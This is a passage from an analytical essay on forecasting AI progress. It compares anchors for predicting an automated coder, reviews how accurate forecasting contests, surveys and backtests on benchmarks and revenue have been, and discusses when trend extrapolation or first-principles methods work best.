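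A deeper problem is that weights that add up to one imply that one of the five models is essentially right. Biological anchors had the shortest timeline of the five, although brain emulation gave a slightly higher chance by 2100. Its chance by 2050 was 47%, and no set of positive weights adding up to one could have produced a higher figure, even though biological anchors assumed algorithmic progress far slower than what followed.

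### Three anchors for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project combined methods differently in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast uses one input-based model, but three methods, called anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

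The first anchor was METR's time horizon, which the model already used. It has the best measurements, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need or how sharply horizons will accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter for this acceleration could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests that estimates of uplift would give much narrower ranges.

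Coding uplift, the second anchor, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the extra speed, uplift minus 1. In a simplified version, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

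Present uplift is the least certain of these numbers. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4. Using 4 in the formula brings the date forward to September 2027, while using 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. These dates are still much less than two decades apart.

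The growth rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant overestimate would affect the level of uplift more than the doubling time, but one that grew with enthusiasm for newer models would distort both.

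Revenue was the third anchor. AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the ECI, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

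Each of the three people chose weights for the anchors, and the model mixed the resulting distributions. As a group they gave uplift the most weight, because the level needed for an automated coder is clearer and the trend should stay closer to exponential. They relied on arguments about how well each anchor works because they had no record of past errors to put into Bates and Granger's formula.

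The three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking and which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because his revenue guesses could easily have led to a very different year. But all three anchors ran through the same model, with the same assumptions about how compute and research would grow, and the same person supplied the guesses. The post concedes that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

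Their overall medians still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

As a fourth check, Kokotajlo compared actual progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But that percentage is a pooled figure, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, got different results depending on how they pooled. Individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, and they preferred these figures. Using 58% instead of 84% would delay the automated coder by nearly a year, to spring 2028.

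The anchors' agreement did not keep the forecasts stable: less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much earlier. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August model distributions had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

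That estimate may be wrong. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, after seeing one new report, the forecasters found their August mixture too narrow. Mixing three anchors had covered their uncertainty about how to define the milestone's requirements, but all three used the same model of how much AI was already speeding up research.

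The November update also compares several methods for forecasting an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's reports of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The AI Futures model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Most of these dates depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If those overstate the speed-up, most of the forecasts will be too early, however the forecasters weight them.

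## Which methods have been most accurate on AI so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of full coding automation, so the track record covers mostly benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. Panels of forecasters have usually underestimated these, and simple trend lines have done about as well as people. Some forecasts have also been too high, including some for a popular coding benchmark and several announced by company leaders. Input-based models mostly forecast milestones that haven't happened yet, so researchers have mainly checked the models' inputs, as the post-mortem on Biological Anchors did.

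### The contests of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first year's results.

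| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tail of the forecast distributions. On MATH, the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025. But the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the best score before it was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high.

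Steinhardt had other evidence that progress was surprising. He had paid Samotsvety, the forecasting team that Epoch AI later weighted heavily, for a separate forecast of performance on the MATH benchmark in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. He looked at the overall trend, then listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each could add. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. He forgot to include that larger models usually train on more data too. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. These results are weak evidence for his method because they cover only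 two benchmarks.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked about MATH and MMLU. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
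| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On these four outcomes, the experts' average log score is 1.55 and the superforecasters' is 2.60, where lower is better. The experts gave the outcomes nearly three times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still thought them unlikely. Neither group was cautious about technology in general, since both overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024. The experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

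The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. This comparison covers all 38 resolved questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or rare events. It therefore doesn't show that extrapolation would have been most accurate on the AI questions alone, especially since the MATH benchmark had hardly any past results to extrapolate from.

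### Six formulas and 38 models

Forecasters in a contest can use any method, so the results are weak evidence about which methods are accurate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested methods directly by backtesting six formulas on 38 language models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard.

Two of the formulas fit an S-curve directly from a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute to its benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of capability, then fit an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The general measure is either PC-1 or Elo. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Elo is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

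The researchers sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each formula to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only the best models so far counted towards the error. In the table, an error of 0.10 means predictions were typically off by ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
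|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicts PC-1 from release date, then predicts the benchmark score from PC-1. Compute did slightly better than release date in the one-step version and worse in the other two. The compute formulas also had an advantage that a real forecaster wouldn't have, because they used the actual training compute of the models being predicted.

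This is still not a fair test of input-based forecasting models, because training compute leaves out better algorithms. A release date reflects those indirectly, and the input-based models in earlier sections include both compute and algorithms. The backtest was also small. Some test periods lasted only two months, and few AI models in each period set a new record, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could be noise.

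### People against a formula in 2025

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well agents would perform at the start of 2026, with one forecast for a simple agent and another for the best publicly reported agents. They used the runner-up method, which has Elo ratings as an intermediate step, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating but many lack some benchmark scores.

The website AI Digest ran a survey at about the same time, covering the same three benchmarks. Most of the 421 respondents were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results, which allow the closest thing to a direct comparison between a formula and a group of people.

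| Benchmark | Formula, simple agent | Formula, best agents | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best public scores can test only the forecasts for the best agents. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the formula was off by an average of 11 points and the survey by 14. The two methods look about equally accurate. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, which suggests that the benchmarks themselves behaved unexpectedly.

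On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the survey was much closer. The formula had only METR's results to work from, and METR hadn't tried hard to get the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI systems got there about a year before the central date. (The 1.13 covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with either forecast.)

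The survey's best result was partly luck. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

Many respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure that was too low, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates they had in mind would have led to about $19 billion at most even with a corrected figure.

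### Forecasts for 2026

By autumn 2026, AI progress had already exceeded several forecasts for the end of the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his forecasts with those of other groups over 18 months. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. All the forecasts below are for the end of 2026.

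| Forecaster and date | Target | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, for LEAP | FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, for LEAP | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd, for LEAP | 80% time horizon | 6 hours | On track, by Todd's account |
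| LEAP superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | FrontierMath, without its hardest tier | about 80% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon | 24 hours | Beyond what METR's suite could reliably measure |

Most panellists gave lower forecasts than Todd's 32% and 23%, so they were further off than he was. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, three-quarters of superforecasters expected scores below 60% even by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most and AI experts did somewhat better.

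Published AI researchers also seem to have underestimated progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

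He attributes his errors to his methods. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older trend. He also measured progress in percentage points instead of on a log scale. He had fixed both by the end of 2025, and says his later forecasts were better.

Cotra reasoned in much the same way about the 50% time horizon. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. She withdrew the forecast in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, so she relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would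 take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

Cotra's error came from giving too little weight to the recent period, so it should not count as a defeat for trend extrapolation. Her two forecasts are close to the results of one method applied to two periods. The 89-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2024 would have given a time horizon of about 122 hours in January. The choice of period mattered most, and a record that lists "trend extrapolation" as a single entry omits it.

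A year earlier, in December 2024, Cotra had made the opposite mistake in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, though she still came third. But her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

She also wrote ten qualitative forecasts for 2026, from winning video games to organising a wedding, and scored them five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and event planning. She estimated milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. However, she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and she scored the forecasts with a lot of help from AI models.

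### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-documented overestimate. Its writers graded their 2025 predictions by pace, where 100% means a quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% in February 2026 and raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take 16 months.

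The average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

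The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on which predicted curve is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the AI Futures Project's published graph, which contained an error. An outsider would reasonably grade the published curve.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and he has a case. A forecast that is a third too fast is much closer than one that puts a 2026 score in 2030. The scenario was also meant as the single most likely course of events, which isn't the same as a median forecast. But a record of benchmarks and revenue can't test its central prediction, that AI would take over coding and then research during 2027.

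Some of the clearest misses have come from company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including three by company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

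Todd thinks that leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked well. In the terms used for *AI 2027*, that is 33% to 100% of the predicted pace. His claim can be true even if the ledger is right, because a prediction counts as "missed" whether it was three months late or ten years late. The ledger is also a deliberate selection of the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

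Anthropic's most ambitious forecast, that what it calls powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* gave this a chance of about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI because Anthropic's was too vague to score.

Forecasts of wider effects have a mixed record. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and 0.6% did. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. That was easy to get right,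 since large changes in national output within two years are rare.

LEAP forecasters may have overestimated the growth of AI use, even though their forecast of its level was too low. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But they were forecasting a doubling from a baseline of 2%, which has since been revised to about 4.1%. Measured from the revised baseline, use grew by only about 40%.

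### An open question about acceleration

The forecast most directly relevant to automated research can't be scored yet. In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median chance of 20% to a threefold acceleration of AI progress, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

This counts only if effective compute grows by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two.

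This is unresolved and could stay that way until the end of 2028. Even then, someone would have to judge how much extra compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer models. METR's November 2026 estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled doesn't settle the question, because it uses a different baseline, concerns one company and falls short of a threefold increase.

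Forecasters already disagreed about what early evidence would mean. They thought AI systems beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would tell them little about a coming acceleration, because many of them expected this to happen by 2027 anyway. Success on month-long research projects would tell them more, and when the superforecasters assumed such success, their estimate came close to the experts'.

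### How an acceleration can reward a lean

So far, people who expected fast AI progress seem to have made more accurate forecasts. They may have understood AI better, or they may just tend to guess high and have made their forecasts in years when high guesses turned out to be accurate.

It is hard to tell which methods have been most accurate. Suppose, for example, next year's progress will be either fast or slow, with equal chances. In a fast year, AI passes 90% of the thresholds forecasters are asked about, and in a slow year it passes 10%. Ana knows this and gives every threshold a 50% chance, while Ben always gives 90%.

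| Average Brier score | Fast year | Slow year | Expected before the year starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (always 90%) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Ana has the better forecast, but if AI progress is fast that year, Ben will beat her easily. He would beat her more reliably on a hundred questions than on ten, because adding questions from the same year only measures the effect of that year's luck more precisely.

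Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of computer use, were closely correlated with those on the survey's three other benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.8, the forecast errors on five benchmarks carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The survey's intervals aren't independent either. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of 146 people's intervals contained the answer, but all of them were forecasts of the same outcome.

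Scoring forecasts early adds a further bias. A forecast for December can be proved too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be proved too high until December. A comparison made in October, like Todd's, will therefore find underestimates more easily than overestimates. For example, Todd suspects that his own median forecast of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 is too high, but in October it still counted as within his range.

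Still, expecting faster progress hasn't always made forecasts more accurate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than other respondents did, but they were no more accurate. People with later dates scored slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anyone who strongly favoured fast progress would also have forecast SWE-bench Verified scores poorly.

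Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 for MATH and MMLU were already far too low, before the speed-up of 2024. But older forecasts were not always too low. In a survey from about six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that overall they had been "just right". A forecaster who now adds a fixed correction for past underestimates is assuming that the next few years will be like 2021 to 2026.

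In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier (*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026). If progress slows, those higher forecasts could in turn prove systematically too high.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would test people and formulas on the same questions, on the same day, with the same data. The 2025 comparison came close to this by accident, but it covered only three benchmarks. Many survey respondents had also seen o3's results, while the formula did not account for reasoning models.

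Forecasters also have to specify each method in advance. For a trend line, they have to name the period to fit, the scale and the AI models to include, because Cotra's case shows how much the choice of period matters. For an input-based model, they also have to forecast the inputs. The backtest gave the model the true training compute, so it didn't test that step.

The questions should include some that an optimist is likely to get wrong. For example, resistance to misleading images progressed more slowly than forecasters expected in 2022, and no AI system had organised a wedding by August 2026. Questions about public opinion, employment and adoption would also help. Every method should give a full probability distribution, which should be graded with a proper scoring rule only after the question closes. The comparison should also include the persuasion tournament's two simple rules, "no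 change" and "same trend", because a method that can't beat them isn't worth using.

Most importantly, the comparison needs several separate periods, each counted once however many questions it contains. If two methods are equally good and years are independent, a method picked in advance will win five years in a row by luck about 3% of the time (1/32). Few AI forecasting records are that long. Researchers can test formulas sooner by backtesting them from many past dates, including periods of slow progress, but they can't do this with human forecasters.

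The next large group of questions from the persuasion tournament closes in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

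## How the best method varies with lead time, data and target

No method has proved the most accurate for AI overall, but a method might be reliably better under certain conditions, such as a short lead time or a benchmark with a long history. The AI record is too short to test this properly, but energy costs and business statistics have longer records.

### Experts and formulas on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) backtested forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, comparing forecasts that started from earlier years with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for estimates and ranges. The rest came from formulas based on either Moore's law, which in its general form assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each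 year, or Wright's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total deployment doubles.

The formulas predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their medians were closer, and their ranges were more likely to contain the actual cost. But both methods predicted too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Formulas fitted to earlier years couldn't account for that change, and the experts underestimated it.

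In a comparison of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas. This is consistent with the retrospective reviews cited in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), in which experts were often seriously overconfident. Experts may also have a social reason to avoid predicting large changes. Gambhir, who studies energy cost forecasts, told Quartz that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar power costs have already fallen that fast.

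CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* acknowledges a limitation: the formulas' win comes from a single period and from technologies whose costs are correlated. The formulas also need data to fit, and a new technology has hardly any deployment history.

Experts forecast costs poorly, especially for new technologies, but they can reliably judge how complex a component's design is and how much customisation it needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked experts to rate both traits, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. In AI, a forecaster could similarly ask engineers how easily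 a computer can check the answers to a new kind of task, then use the growth rates of benchmarks that are about equally easy to check.

Even when forecasters use a formula instead of an expert, the forecast depends on which formula they choose. *The structure of technological learning* compares several defensible models for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. The models' cost projections differed materially even at the same learning rate, because they made different assumptions about which technologies, regions and components share learning.

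### Weights that depend on the data

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm that the runner-up in the M4 competition used to decide which methods suit which data.

1. The algorithm computes features of each series in a large collection, such as its length and the strength of its trend.
2. It learns which weights on a set of forecasting methods give the smallest average error for series with those features.
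3. For a new series, it computes the same features, looks up the weights and averages the methods' forecasts.

FFORMA's error on the competition's overall accuracy measure was about 7% lower than that of the organisers' plain average of three methods. FFORMA also drew on a larger set of methods, so the learned weights may account for only part of the gain. In *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) later beat FFORMA on the same data, using automatically generated features and a more varied set of methods.

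The best method therefore depends on the data, in ways that an algorithm can learn. But the gain from learned weights was modest, and AI has far too few data series for an algorithm to learn them. Someone forecasting AI progress has to start with a condition under which there is already reason to expect one method to do better, and then check it against the few cases available.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

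Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the choice of method should depend on whether AI can already do the task. If it can, at least at some minimal level, he thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast it will improve. If AI can't do the task at all, or does it very badly, he thinks it is much better to reason from first principles, estimating the task's difficulty from what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists, and how much it costs to tell an AI system whether it succeeded.

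His main evidence is that experts repeatedly failed to foresee new abilities. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. Economists then described AI as a "prediction machine" shortly before systems that generate text and images became dominant. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

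These examples show that people tend to picture future AI as a better version of present AI. They are weaker evidence against extending a measured trend, because none of these forecasters fitted a curve to capability scores.

Erdil estimates that human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, since the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Erdil infers that AI developers mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

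Evolution found the human brain's algorithm using at most 10^45 FLOP, a ceiling that Erdil takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total, and he expected this to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by 2030. If developers are equally likely to find a comparable algorithm at each of the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude remaining, the chance that they find it by 2030 is 16% to 20%. Erdil uses 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model. He says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

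The estimate depends heavily on the compute ceiling. If the search needed at most 10^38 FLOP and developers had already used 10^30, the same reasoning would give 3/8, or 38%. The method also can't be used to predict when AI will score 20% on a given test.

It does better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Erdil expected AI to reach human level first at tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution hasn't given people especially efficient algorithms, which would put scientific reasoning ahead of seeing and moving. Progress since then partly supports him. Cotra found that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts for 2026, while event planning was only roughly on track.

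### Near zero, in mid-range and near the ceiling

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of Erdil's claim because scores on it started near zero. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best score rose from 2.5% at launch to 16.1% in under eight months.

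When the benchmark launched, there was no trend to extend. Later, when the record was 4.17%, a forecaster who expected the next record to repeat the previous gain would have predicted about 6% if they measured the gain in percentage points, or 7% if they measured it on a log scale. The next three models tested scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 16.1%, so the trend forecast was about right for one of them and far too low for the best.

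First principles wouldn't have helped much either, since the brain's existence proves that such projects are possible but not when AI will complete a sixth of them. In May 2026, Marcus guessed from intuition in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%. The guess of under 20% looks right, since the 16.1% score came from a later Anthropic model, Fable 5.

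Even with two measurements, forecasts from a low score depend mostly on the choice of scale. The table shows the forecasts if the same gain repeats over an equally long period, measured in percentage points and in logits.

| Measure | Change so far | Next, in percentage points | Next, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 16.1% in 8 months | 30% | 59% |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% in 7 months | 69% | 71% |

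The two scales nearly agree for mid-range scores, which is one reason extrapolation works better there. The same contrast appears within one benchmark, MATH. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated its jump from a very low score in 2022, but Steinhardt's trend-based forecast a year later was close.

When scores on a benchmark are still near zero, a forecaster can use the trend in another measure. The most accurate formula in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest first predicted a general capability measure, then used that to predict the benchmark score. The other measure has to be related to the target, though. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that speech recognition scores in 2013 did not indicate that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

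Scoring on a finer scale also helps. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, so a pass-fail score would show no progress. On METR's graded scale, however, the models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, according to Newsroom America.

A score near the ceiling is easy to forecast because it can hardly rise further, but it is a weak measure of capability. On a test of 50 problems, going from 47 correct answers to 48 raises the logit by 0.43, which is nearly three months of progress at the pace of OpenAI's research tasks.

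METR's time horizons had the same problem. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

Marcus suggests demanding a higher success rate, since a suite that is too easy at 50% is still hard enough at 80% or 95%. The success rate chosen can also change the apparent trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

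Erdil is right that a benchmark's own trend is a poor guide when scores are near zero. But for forecasts of a year or two, it is usually better to extrapolate a related trend with more data and use first principles to check whether the result is possible.

### Short and long lead times

Erdil also advises against relying on today's rate of progress for forecasts more than a few years ahead. The error formula for fitted trends gives a rough idea of when to switch to an input-based model. An input-based model can be wrong about how much computation a milestone needs, and that error is the same size at every lead time. If the error is one order of magnitude, it equals about a year of recent growth in effective compute, or three doublings of the time horizon at 120 days each.

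If a trend is based on two and a half years of data and yearly shocks are half a doubling, its typical error reaches three doublings after about eight years. If the shocks are a full doubling, this takes less than four years. The calculation favours the input-based model because it leaves out the error in forecasting that model's inputs. It also assumes that the forecaster extending the trend knows what horizon the milestone requires. Even so, a well-measured trend is hard to beat over a year or two, and its advantage fades over five to ten.

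When forecasting only a few months ahead, people with inside knowledge may do better than either method. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anyone who had used them had information about future benchmark scores that was not in any public trend.

### When a benchmark stands for real work

Governments and companies usually care less about a benchmark score than about the ability it is supposed to represent, such as doing a research engineer's job. The forecaster then has to infer that ability from the score, and an accurate forecast of the score doesn't test that inference.

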